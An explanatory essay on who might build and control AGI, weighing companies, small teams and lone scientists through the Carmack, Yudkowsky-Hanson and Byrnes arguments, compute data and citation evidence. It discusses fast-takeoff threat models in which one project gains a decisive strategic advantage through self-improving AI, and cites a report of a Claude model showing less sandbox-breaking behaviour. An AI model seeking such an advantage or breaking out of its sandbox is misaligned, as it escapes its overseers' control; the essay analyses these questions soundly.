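# Will one company, one research group or one scientist build AGI, and who would control it?

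## Three questions: who has the ideas, who builds the system, who controls it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Some people who expect AGI think it will come from a single source, such as a leading company, a small research team or a lone scientist. Others think it needs too many ideas, too much money and too many suppliers for any one of them to build alone.

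How much this disagreement matters depends largely on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project that went through the takeoff alone in a few weeks might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. If the takeoff lasted years and a dozen projects went through it at the same time, the first to finish might gain little more than publicity and a few months of extra sales.

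### How a frontier model is made

The systems closest to AGI in December 2026 grew out of large language models, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models at or near the highest level of ability of the day. Its engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable numbers called weights. Pre-training sets the weights by having the network predict text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun* (2024), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained that the network takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the model picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. LeCun put a typical training set at about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day 170,000 years to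 finish. OpenAI says the training data for its model GPT-5.6 included publicly available information from the internet. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's models learn in this way to reason at length before they answer, try several approaches and catch their own mistakes, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report on GPT-6.2. Developers also train for alignment, which means getting the model to do what they and its users intend. Then they test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves AI. Finally, the company runs the model in data centres and charges for its use.

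Each of these stages uses compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI models. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run up to then.

A training run produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model or train it further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers send requests over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download. Cognition, an American maker of coding tools, built its SWE-2.1 coding model by applying reinforcement learning to open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according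 to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. This saved Cognition the expense of pre-training its own model. Moonshot cannot take back files that another company has already downloaded.

### Three senses of "producing" AGI

Someone who predicts that a particular company or person will "produce" AGI may mean that this company or person will originate the ideas behind it, be the first to build a working system from those ideas, whoever thought of them, or control the resulting system. Control here means holding the weights, deciding who may use the system and for what, and being able to switch it off.

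Different parties discovered penicillin, turned it into a medicine and controlled its supply. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mould killed bacteria around it. He published the finding but never developed a usable medicine from it. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the substance and began treating patients in 1941. American drug companies then learned to make it in bulk, and during the war the American government decided how to divide the supply between the armed forces and civilians. Most people remember Fleming, although he had little say in who received the drug.

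People arguing about AGI can easily confuse these three questions. Thousands of researchers have contributed ideas to modern AI, but a single company could still end up in control of the result. And although only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, some of the ideas may come from outside them. LeCun treats the questions separately. He told Lex Fridman that human-level AI would come from many different people's work, not from one effort. In the same conversation he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a bigger danger than everything else, because a few companies might come to control most of what people read and hear. His employer was then giving away its own models' weights, so this was also an argument for the company's strategy.

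Control also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two newest models are the same underlying model, offered on different terms. Any paying customer can use Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and that an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can apply for Mythos. Customers can therefore use the system without having any say over which of its abilities are on offer. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this power, because users who run the model on their own machines can train the restrictions away.

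### Who might do it

A corporation is the candidate most people have in mind today. It can hire hundreds of researchers, buy or rent the chips, and keep the weights to itself, so the case for it is strongest on who builds the system and who controls it. It may not need to have the ideas itself, because it can build on other people's discoveries by reading published research and hiring well.

The case for a research department or small team rests more on ideas, since a few very able people might find something that much larger groups have missed. Such a team may work at a university, in a start-up or inside a large company. Where it works strongly affects who controls the system, because an employer usually owns what its staff invent and also pays for the computers.

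Whether one person could invent AGI is a separate question from whether one person could control it. In the lone-inventor story, a scientist working more or less alone discovers the principle of general intelligence and gets a machine to run it. LeCun rejected this story and blamed science fiction and Hollywood for its popularity. But a chief executive or head of government who commands the organisation that holds the weights could control AGI without having contributed any ideas to it, so evidence against a lone inventor doesn't rule out a lone controller.

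A fourth answer is that no single company, research group or scientist will produce AGI. On this view, the ideas come from a whole field, the chips, money and data come from many firms, and several developers reach the same level at about the same time. This answer is mainly about who has the ideas and who builds the system. Its defenders often add that power will stay spread out too, but that needs a separate argument.

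AI itself complicates the question of who has the ideas. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, Axios reports. The company rates GPT-6.2 as "high" for AI self-improvement. Geekweek explains that a model with this rating can speed up research on its successors, for example by proposing changes to code, training methods or design, though humans still supervise the work. If a growing share of the useful ideas comes from models running in a company's own data centres, the company with the best model and the most compute gets those ideas first and need not publish them. The same organisation would then be more likely to both have the ideas and build the system than was the case with penicillin.

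### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies have the strongest public models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of open-source software would accept a model's code, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, at a twentieth of the cost. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* describes Gemini 4 Carbon as the company's most powerful model, but the smaller and faster Gemini 4 Neon, also from November, beats it on some tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that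 Neon took first place on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, with 56.3%, against 53.9% for Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

So the order of the three depends on the task and on what a user values, and it sometimes changes from week to week. In *AI #197*, in early December, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and thought it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He kept doing most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday tasks.

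The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Some delay is inevitable because developers test finished models before releasing them. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after judging that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level the company calls "critical", and then gave it to a limited set of organisations before the public. Other signs also suggest that the companies can do more than their public models show. While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic held back certain research abilities that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at the level of Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch. OpenAI has also described Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the "high" rating for self-improvement,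 as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The phrase "externally released" suggests, but does not prove, that an internal model reached that rating earlier.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and are some months behind the leading American systems. No university or individual is among the leading developers. At the end of 2026, a small group of companies builds the most capable systems, and they are close enough in capability that none of them is first at everything.

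### Whether AGI will have a date

LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that AGI is "not going to be an event". If he is right, there will be no single moment when someone becomes the first to build it. He expected systems to improve at learning from video, remembering, reasoning and planning at different rates, and said that making these abilities work together would take longer still. He sees intelligence as a collection of skills plus the ability to learn new ones efficiently. On this view, two systems with different skills cannot be ranked on a single scale, so there is no one point at which a machine matches people.

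Some of what LeCun said in that interview now looks wrong. He said that language models could reason only in a very primitive way and "certainly can't plan". But in 2026, Mynavi News reports, about a thousand agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which is hard to do without planning. His point about dates does not depend on those judgements, and the events of the past few months tend to support it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI and that it might be "about this model", but he left it to users to decide, according to Axios. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects like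 those people are paid to do online, Astra scored 20.8% and Fable 5.2, two months later, scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic. Someone who judges by mathematics could reasonably date AGI to 2026 or before, while someone who asks whether a machine can do nearly all paid mental work would say it has not arrived.

The change could still be fast, even if the boundary is blurred. Fridman pressed LeCun with the example of nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal which country got there first. LeCun replied that AI would progress continuously, with no breakthrough discovery and no Manhattan Project to follow it. That is a forecast about speed and about rivals keeping up, and it does not follow from intelligence having many sides. One developer could get far ahead of the others within a few months of continuous progress. Without an agreed date for AGI, several companies could claim to be first,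 each by its own definition. But at any given time, someone holds the weights of the most capable systems and someone decides on their use, whether or not anyone agrees to call those systems AGI.

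## Could one scientist, a small team or a university department do it?

The leading developers are all companies, but some people expect an individual or a university to take the decisive step towards AGI. They think the large companies are building the wrong kind of system and that a few missing ideas, which anyone might come up with, would lead to a better one.

### Carmack's case for one programmer

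John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, made the case for the individual on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He thought the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write, whereas a web browser or an operating system has millions. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He thought early versions of them were probably in old papers, abandoned because computers were then too weak to make them work, and that the big companies were too busy matching each other's latest results to look for them. He concluded that a single person might have more leverage than ever before.

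Carmack gave the individual a smaller part than this suggests. His recipe also called for "GPUs at scale". His milestone was an AI that could learn about as well as a toddler with a learning disability, and he put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at 55 to 60%. After that, he said, large numbers of engineers and educators could take over. So one person might have the ideas and write the first program, but a large organisation would turn it into something that could do people's jobs. He also did not believe in a fast takeoff.

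John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022. In an interview excerpted in Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI*, he described his plan as having "zero near-term business opportunities". He worried that companies that had raised billions would stop at the first profitable product. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, later joined him. By 2025 Keen had six researchers, according to Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for a talk Carmack gave that year. The team had set language models aside in favour of programs that learn from their own experience, and were testing these on old Atari games.

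Their main project was a robot that watches an Atari game through a camera and works a real joystick. Its program runs on a laptop's graphics chip and learns as it plays. In most such research the game waits until the program has chosen its move. Carmack wanted to know what would go wrong if the game kept running, as the real world does. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that anyone can build for under $1,000 and that ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. The team found that even small differences between the conditions in which a program learned and those in which it later played could badly hurt its performance. This finding is useful to people who work on robots, but it is a long way from AGI. In his slides, Carmack lists "Avoided larger experiments too long" as one misstep.

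Carmack was still doing AI research every day in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *John Carmack reflects on the hardware that made Wolfenstein 3D* (2026). His forecast of 2030 can't be called wrong yet, but Keen has publicly shown a well-made test bench and some findings about it, and none of the missing insights.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a small group of programmers who find some deep new insights, combine them with published ones, and go down to their basement to build an AI that can reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a name he had borrowed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the two men's predictions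 had fared, quotes a passage from elsewhere in which he expected the jump in ability to take weeks or hours.

He argued from the size of the human genome, which he said holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk. Some 30,000 genes have to build the whole body, so he concluded that whatever makes a brain intelligent must be fairly compact. Judging by what cognitive science did and did not yet understand, he guessed that about ten more insights were needed, each comparable to Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of causality. He admitted that this number was more intuition than measurement. Hanson answered that a mind's power comes mostly from the many particular things it knows.

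Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defended much of Yudkowsky's picture when most AI safety researchers had given it up. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, does not think language models will ever become superintelligent, however much companies add to them. He cites the human cortex as evidence that there is at least one better, more powerful learning method that AI researchers have not found. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and it learns to see, speak, do science and run companies, though nobody knows how.

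Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI using this method could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. Finding the method may take a lot of work, and for most of that time it will look irrelevant next to language models. But once it does anything impressive, he expects another 0 to 30 person-years of research to take it to superintelligence, within two years at most and possibly within a single training run. Self-improvement might speed this up, but his argument does not depend on it.

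The three versions rest on different premises:

| | Carmack, 2022 | Yudkowsky, 2011 | Byrnes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Fewer than six insights | About ten insights | A fairly simple learning method, like the brain's |
| Who does the work | One programmer, then many engineers | A small team, then the AI itself | A small group, once the method shows promise |
| Compute | Many GPUs | Not the main obstacle | About one gaming GPU |
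| Speed of takeoff | Slow | Weeks or hours | Two years or less |
| Secrecy | Plays no part | The team keeps its insights private | Needed if the leader wants time for safety work |

The 2011 version of the argument has held up worst on compute. Yudkowsky told his audience that adding people or computers would not solve AI. The systems closest to AGI today came from companies that used large amounts of both. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concluded that he had badly overrated clever algorithms compared with more resources. Byrnes avoids this objection by predicting a change of method, after which past experience with compute would no longer apply. But nobody has trained such a system, so his estimate rests on opinions about what the brain computes.

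### Short programs can be hard to find

Language models support Carmack's premise about short code. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a critic addressed as Ryan wrote that a 30-page guide could convey the core of how a modern language model works. Developing these models still took many years of research, so people may try many wrong programs before they find the right one, even if it is short.

Suppose that six insights are missing and researchers have 100 plausible candidates for each. If each correct candidate gives a small improvement by itself, they can test the candidates one at a time and need at most 600 experiments. If nothing improves until all six are in place, they have up to a trillion combinations to test (100 to the sixth power), even though the finished program is just as short.

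Even in the easy case, one person would need years of computing time. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long it takes to train models on the kind of equipment academics have. Training a language model with a billion weights took 18 days on four A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, even after they had tuned the software for speed. Six hundred runs of that size would keep one such machine busy for almost 30 years. A company with 2,400 GPUs to spare could finish them all in 18 days by running them at once. A lone researcher could test on smaller models instead. One with 160 million weights takes three days to train, which brings the total down to about five years. But some ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, so the ideas that worked would need testing again at full size. If Byrnes is right about compute, at least the experiments with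 the new method would avoid these long waits.

So it matters a great deal whether progress towards the method comes in visible steps. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that it must, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps, so the brain's algorithm has to consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Byrnes replied that a half-finished copy of the algorithm may do nothing that language models cannot already do, and so go unnoticed until it is nearly complete. Another commenter compared it to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may not run until the last piece is in, even though the original engine was developed in stages.

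A lone scientist faces a problem whether or not the steps toward AGI are visible. If they are visible, other researchers can follow them too, and funded laboratories can join in as soon as the work looks promising. If they are invisible, nobody gets a warning, but the scientist also gets no guidance. To succeed alone, the scientist would have to follow steps that thousands of other researchers cannot see. That could happen, since people do have private hunches that turn out well, but such hunches are a poor basis for expecting it.

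### Keeping a discovery

If someone did find the method, the big companies could catch up quickly. Carmack said in 2022 that they could each reproduce what another had announced within a month or two. They would also need less time for training. Training on eight GPUs for 100 days uses 800 GPU-days, which a company with 10,000 GPUs has available every two hours. Splitting one job across so many chips wastes part of their power, but the run would still take days instead of months. The company could then train a much larger version or run thousands of copies.

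Byrnes's premises would make it even harder for the discoverer to keep control. He expects larger, faster and more numerous copies of a brain-like system to far outperform a single human-level one. He also expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method is known. Cheap training therefore makes an outsider more likely to build AGI but less likely to end up controlling it.

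Ryan doubted that the outsider would get there first. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so they should work on a big cluster before they work on a graphics card. He expected someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Byrnes had pointed to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. He said it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond that. Ryan put the extra compute at 30 to 300 times. A company could schedule that on its own cluster, but someone with one graphics card would need up to 300 cards or up to 300 times as long.

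The discoverer's remaining hope is that nobody else finds out. They must recognise what they have before anyone else does and publish nothing, including early results that would point others in the right direction. Their colleagues must not talk about the work or leave for other jobs. The discoverer must also manage without investors or customers who want to see results, and no rival can be close to the same idea. All of this must hold until the system is too far ahead to catch.

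In 2011 Yudkowsky said that his institute would keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs. Byrnes says that a group with tiny computing bills would be under little pressure to show results to investors. But he believes that the people bringing the new method closer are researchers who try out small models and post their papers and code online. Such researchers are among the least likely to keep a secret, and anyone can read the papers they build on.

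Keen never tried to be secretive, and its history shows how much information and expertise can leave a small team in the normal course of research. Carmack described its plans and mistakes in a public talk and promised to release the robot's design. Then, in July 2026, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed, two of the six people on Carmack's 2025 list, left to start their own laboratory.

### What a university department can do

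A university department has more people than a basement project, and universities have produced many of the ideas in modern AI. Sutton did much of his work at the University of Alberta on reinforcement learning, which is now a standard stage in training frontier models. Academics also check claims that companies have little reason to revisit. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that matches pictures with text. Researchers at first credited its success to the goal it was trained on, but more careful experiments later showed that this goal mattered less than they had thought.

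Very few leading models come from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies alone made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. Epoch chooses models partly by how often researchers cite them, which should favour universities if anything.

The main obstacle is compute. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the language-AI researchers who responded had fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2% had the thousand or more needed to train the largest models of the time. When Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics in April 2024, a typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample was small and recruited partly through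 Twitter, but a US National Science Foundation workshop reached a similar conclusion that December. Its report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), found that most universities were still using A100s, a chip from 2020, while companies were using hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Universities have bought newer chips since then, but so have the companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a model with about seven billion weights took 32 days to train on eight H100s, the best equipment they tested. The largest models whose size is public have around a trillion weights.

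Secrecy is also an obstacle. Developers of 80 of the 95 notable models did not release their training code, so an academic who wants to improve on the latest methods often has to guess what they are. According to the NSF workshop's report, many published results are hard or impossible for academics to reproduce because they lack the data, software and machines used to produce them.

Good ideas can make up for part of the gap. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights. Stanford HAI reports that it does about as well on several tests as Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI with nearly 90 times as many weights, and credits more careful selection of training data. But the institute only matched an existing model on some tests, and any large company can apply the same selection methods to a bigger model.

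Universities can also pool their computing power. One academic surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues was expecting a shared system of 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. That would be about 1/1,700 of the world's total, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, but it is still enough to train a substantial model. But the builder would then be a national programme, and a department would be one of many applicants to whoever ran it and decided what to train and who could use the result.

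### Small laboratories with famous founders

Several well-known scientists have tried to combine the freedom of a small team with the budget of a company. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that year and another $2 billion in 2025. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is spending about $1 billion on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* groups LeCun with David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo and has also set out on his own. Like Sutton, both think machines should learn from experience, as children do.

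None of these laboratories has produced one of the strongest public models of December 2026. This is weak evidence about Safe Superintelligence, which never meant to release anything along the way. The amounts raised are more informative. Sutskever and LeCun are as likely as anyone to have an original idea, but neither has relied on ideas alone. Their companies raised 150 and 50 times as much, respectively, as Keen did in 2022. Investors who put in a billion dollars also expect a say in what happens to the result, so one scientist would not have sole control even if the company succeeded.

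Oak Lab, the Toronto company that Sutton and Javed founded after leaving Keen, is much closer to what Byrnes has in mind. In a statement quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is an AI with a trillion weights that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

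Its first research post addresses a fault in the usual training method, which responds to each mistake by adjusting all the weights that contributed to it, including those that were only responding to noise. According to The Next Web, Sutton and Javed have updated IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's that learns which signals help to predict something and gives credit to those. In their own tests, it picked out a real pattern that the usual method did not separate from the noise. This is still a long way from an agent that can plan. That fits Byrnes's expectation that the right method will look unimpressive until shortly before it works. But the wrong methods look unimpressive too, and an outsider has no good way to tell them apart.

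### One person with a thousand agents

A scientist working alone in 2026 no longer has to write all the code. For the price of a subscription, anyone can use the best public models to program, run experiments and read the literature. The length of the code, which was so important to Carmack in 2022, therefore hardly matters now. Agents can also search the old papers he talked about, covering decades of forgotten work that no person has time to read.

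But rivals have the same agents and can run many more of them. A team of six competing with a company of 3,000 researchers is outnumbered 500 to one. If agents do most of the work on both sides, the outcome depends on how many agents and experiments each side can run. A team with eight GPUs competing with a company that has 100,000 has one GPU for every 12,500 of the company's. Renting agents from a supplier narrows the gap, but the contest then depends on budgets, and the company's is bigger. The thousand agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem show what a large budget can buy when a job divides into parts.

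Agents would help an individual most if experiments were cheap and the hard part was choosing which ideas to test. Someone with good judgement and an unfashionable hunch could then do in a month the tests that used to take years. A company could test the same hunch with a tiny share of its agents, but only if somebody there thought it worth trying. The individual's advantage would last until the first good result became public.

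Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library or a search engine. To explain why nobody has found the brain's method yet, he compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He thought the proof might be simple once someone saw it. In November 2026 a proof was found with the help of AI. This supports his view that a problem can go unsolved for generations and still have an answer within reach, but it counts against his view of language models. If they can help solve problems like this, they may also help find the brain's method, and the companies that own them can run far more of them on the task than any individual can.

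Byrnes says he hardly cares whether people or language models find the new method, because the danger afterwards would be the same. But it makes a big difference to an individual scientist's chances, because the strongest agents belong to companies that are trying to build AGI. Anyone who uses these agents sends questions, code and half-formed ideas to a competitor's computers. The competitor also decides what the agents will do, as Anthropic did when it held back some research abilities of its 5.2 models. Scientists can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but the best open-weight models are some months behind.

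## One large discovery or many small ones

Carmack, Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree about compute and speed, but all three think a few insights, or even a single learning method, separate today's AI from AGI. Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in the 2011 debate, doubts that any insight is that big. If he is right, even a very clever scientist working alone will fail to build AGI, and so will a company that relies only on its own ideas.

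### Hanson's thousands of modules

Hanson gave a full version of his argument in 2014, in reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. By "intelligence" he means average ability across a great many mental tasks. He thinks evolution packed the human brain with modules, specialised parts that each do some piece of mental work well, and that most tasks use many modules at once. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and Hanson argues that shared modules would produce this pattern even without a single underlying power. If two tasks use many of the same modules, a person in whom those modules are good will do well at both, even if the quality of each module varies independently.

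Hanson thinks software grows in a similar way. Programmers build up libraries of modules, and much of their work is writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different circumstances. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and to become much better across that range, it would need better versions of thousands of them. So there is no single place to improve intelligence, and Hanson concludes that no single project can invent it or out-innovate the rest of the world.

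He compares people who expect otherwise to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop, then carrying it into the town square and ordering everyone to bow. Industry actually took thousands of inventions, and it needs thousands of people in thousands of places to run it.

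The comparison only helps if intelligence is like industry rather than a single invention such as the steam engine. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he thinks it is. Most of what people learn at school or at work is useful for something specific, and he thinks these specific tools add up to far more value than the few general ones. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He suspects people who expect a simple key to intelligence are picturing someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume he was better than others at about five things, not 100,000.

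Hanson accepts that one secretive team can make a big jump in a single product. But a nation's economy combines the work of so many teams that no single innovation changes it much. An AGI would have to do nearly all the mental work in an economy, so he expects its abilities to grow the way a nation's do.

### Why lumpiness matters

Progress is lumpy when most of it comes from a few large advances. In AI, lumpiness affects how much warning people get and who can get ahead. Hanson gave the example of an AGI that is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, the discovery has a 0.5% chance of coming next year, and whoever makes it will surprise everyone else.

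Now suppose that AGI depends on 100 discoveries, one after another, each taking two years on average. The expected total wait is still 200 years, but quick and slow steps largely cancel out. For k equal steps of this kind, the standard deviation of the total is the expected total wait divided by the square root of k, so it falls from 200 years for one discovery to 20 for 100. The chance that all 100 discoveries come within the next decade is practically zero, and anyone counting them can see how far along the field is.

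From this and his impression of how much remained to be done, Hanson concluded in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks very wrong, but it depended on his beliefs about both the size of the steps and how fast people would take them. A field with enough researchers and computers can take many small steps quickly, so his mistake about dates is weaker evidence about lumpiness than it seems.

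### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether a few large advances account for more of the progress in AI than in other fields. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if AI is unusual in this way, a few AI papers should have an unusually large share of their field's citations. He expected recent work in machine learning to look much like other fields.

The test depends on a pattern that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano reported in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). A typical biology paper gets more citations than a typical engineering paper, so they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this correction, citations in all 14 fields they studied followed about the same curve, with a few papers far above the average and most below it.

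The regularity was only approximate. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields, using papers from 1999 and the citations they received over ten years. Across all fields together, the most-cited tenth of papers had more than 2.36 times their field's average number of citations. If the curve were universal, about a tenth of the papers in every field would pass that mark, but 7% did in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The differences between fields shrank a lot when they excluded uncited papers, and grew when they counted citations for only three years. This is a problem for testing recent AI research, because the latest papers have not had ten years to collect citations.

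Later data go somewhat against Hanson's expectation. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers get equally many citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was fairly flat until 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before easing slightly.

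This compares computer science with its own past, though, while Hanson wanted to compare AI with other fields. The mix of papers also changed, as AI grew from 40% of the field's publications to over 55%. If AI papers get more citations on average than other computer science papers, that shift alone can change the overall inequality. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers several disciplines. In all of them, citations were more unequal among papers that used AI than among those that did not, and the top fifth of the papers that used AI received about 80% of the citations. But the study is about scientists who use AI as a tool, so it shows little about how AI itself advances.

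Even a perfect version of the test could mislead, because citations measure attention. Authors tend to cite papers that others have already cited, so a fashion can make citations more unequal without any larger discovery behind it. Lu and colleagues found signs of such a fashion in 918,862 moves by researchers between areas of computer science, 54% of which were into AI. Hanson pointed out that citations could also hide a large discovery. If authors give most of their citations to the best few papers in their field, however good those are, the curve would look the same in a field with one enormous breakthrough as in a field with none. An advance that a company keeps secret gets no citations, though it might put that company far ahead.

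Records of what improved a particular system avoid some of these problems. In 2015 a program first beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. It had gained about 400 Elo points, the rating unit used in chess, over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few others added 25 to 35 each, and many small ones added the rest. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly described GPT-4 as the result of a great many small improvements over GPT-3. Both cases fit the pattern Hanson expects, with a few larger advances and many small ones. But the first version of a system often contains unnecessary parts that later versions drop, so a long list of changes may overstate how much was essential.

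### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known evidence against Hanson is AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind presented in October 2017 that learned Go without seeing any human games. It used a single neural network, which improved by playing against itself, while its predecessors had used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. After three days it was better than any human, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then while using just four of Google's AI chips.

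Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that almost everything about AlphaGo Zero was the opposite of what Hanson's view implied. The program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. A single laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from other companies. Go programs had gone from having no real chance against a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any AI rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

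Hanson replied that Go was too narrow to settle the question. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as programs that can sort a million names faster than anyone could. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He had claimed that people would have to combine these tools in very complicated ways to cover everything an economy needs, not that all the tools had already been found. He also compared large advances to earthquakes. Everyone who studies earthquakes expects a big one now and then, so seeing one should hardly change their estimate of how often big ones occur, though he said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

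Go was indeed unusually easy to learn without people, because the rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games and know who won each of them. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, began by studying human games. But Hanson's reply made his view hard to test. If every impressive system short of AGI is one more tool, very little evidence can count against it until AGI arrives.

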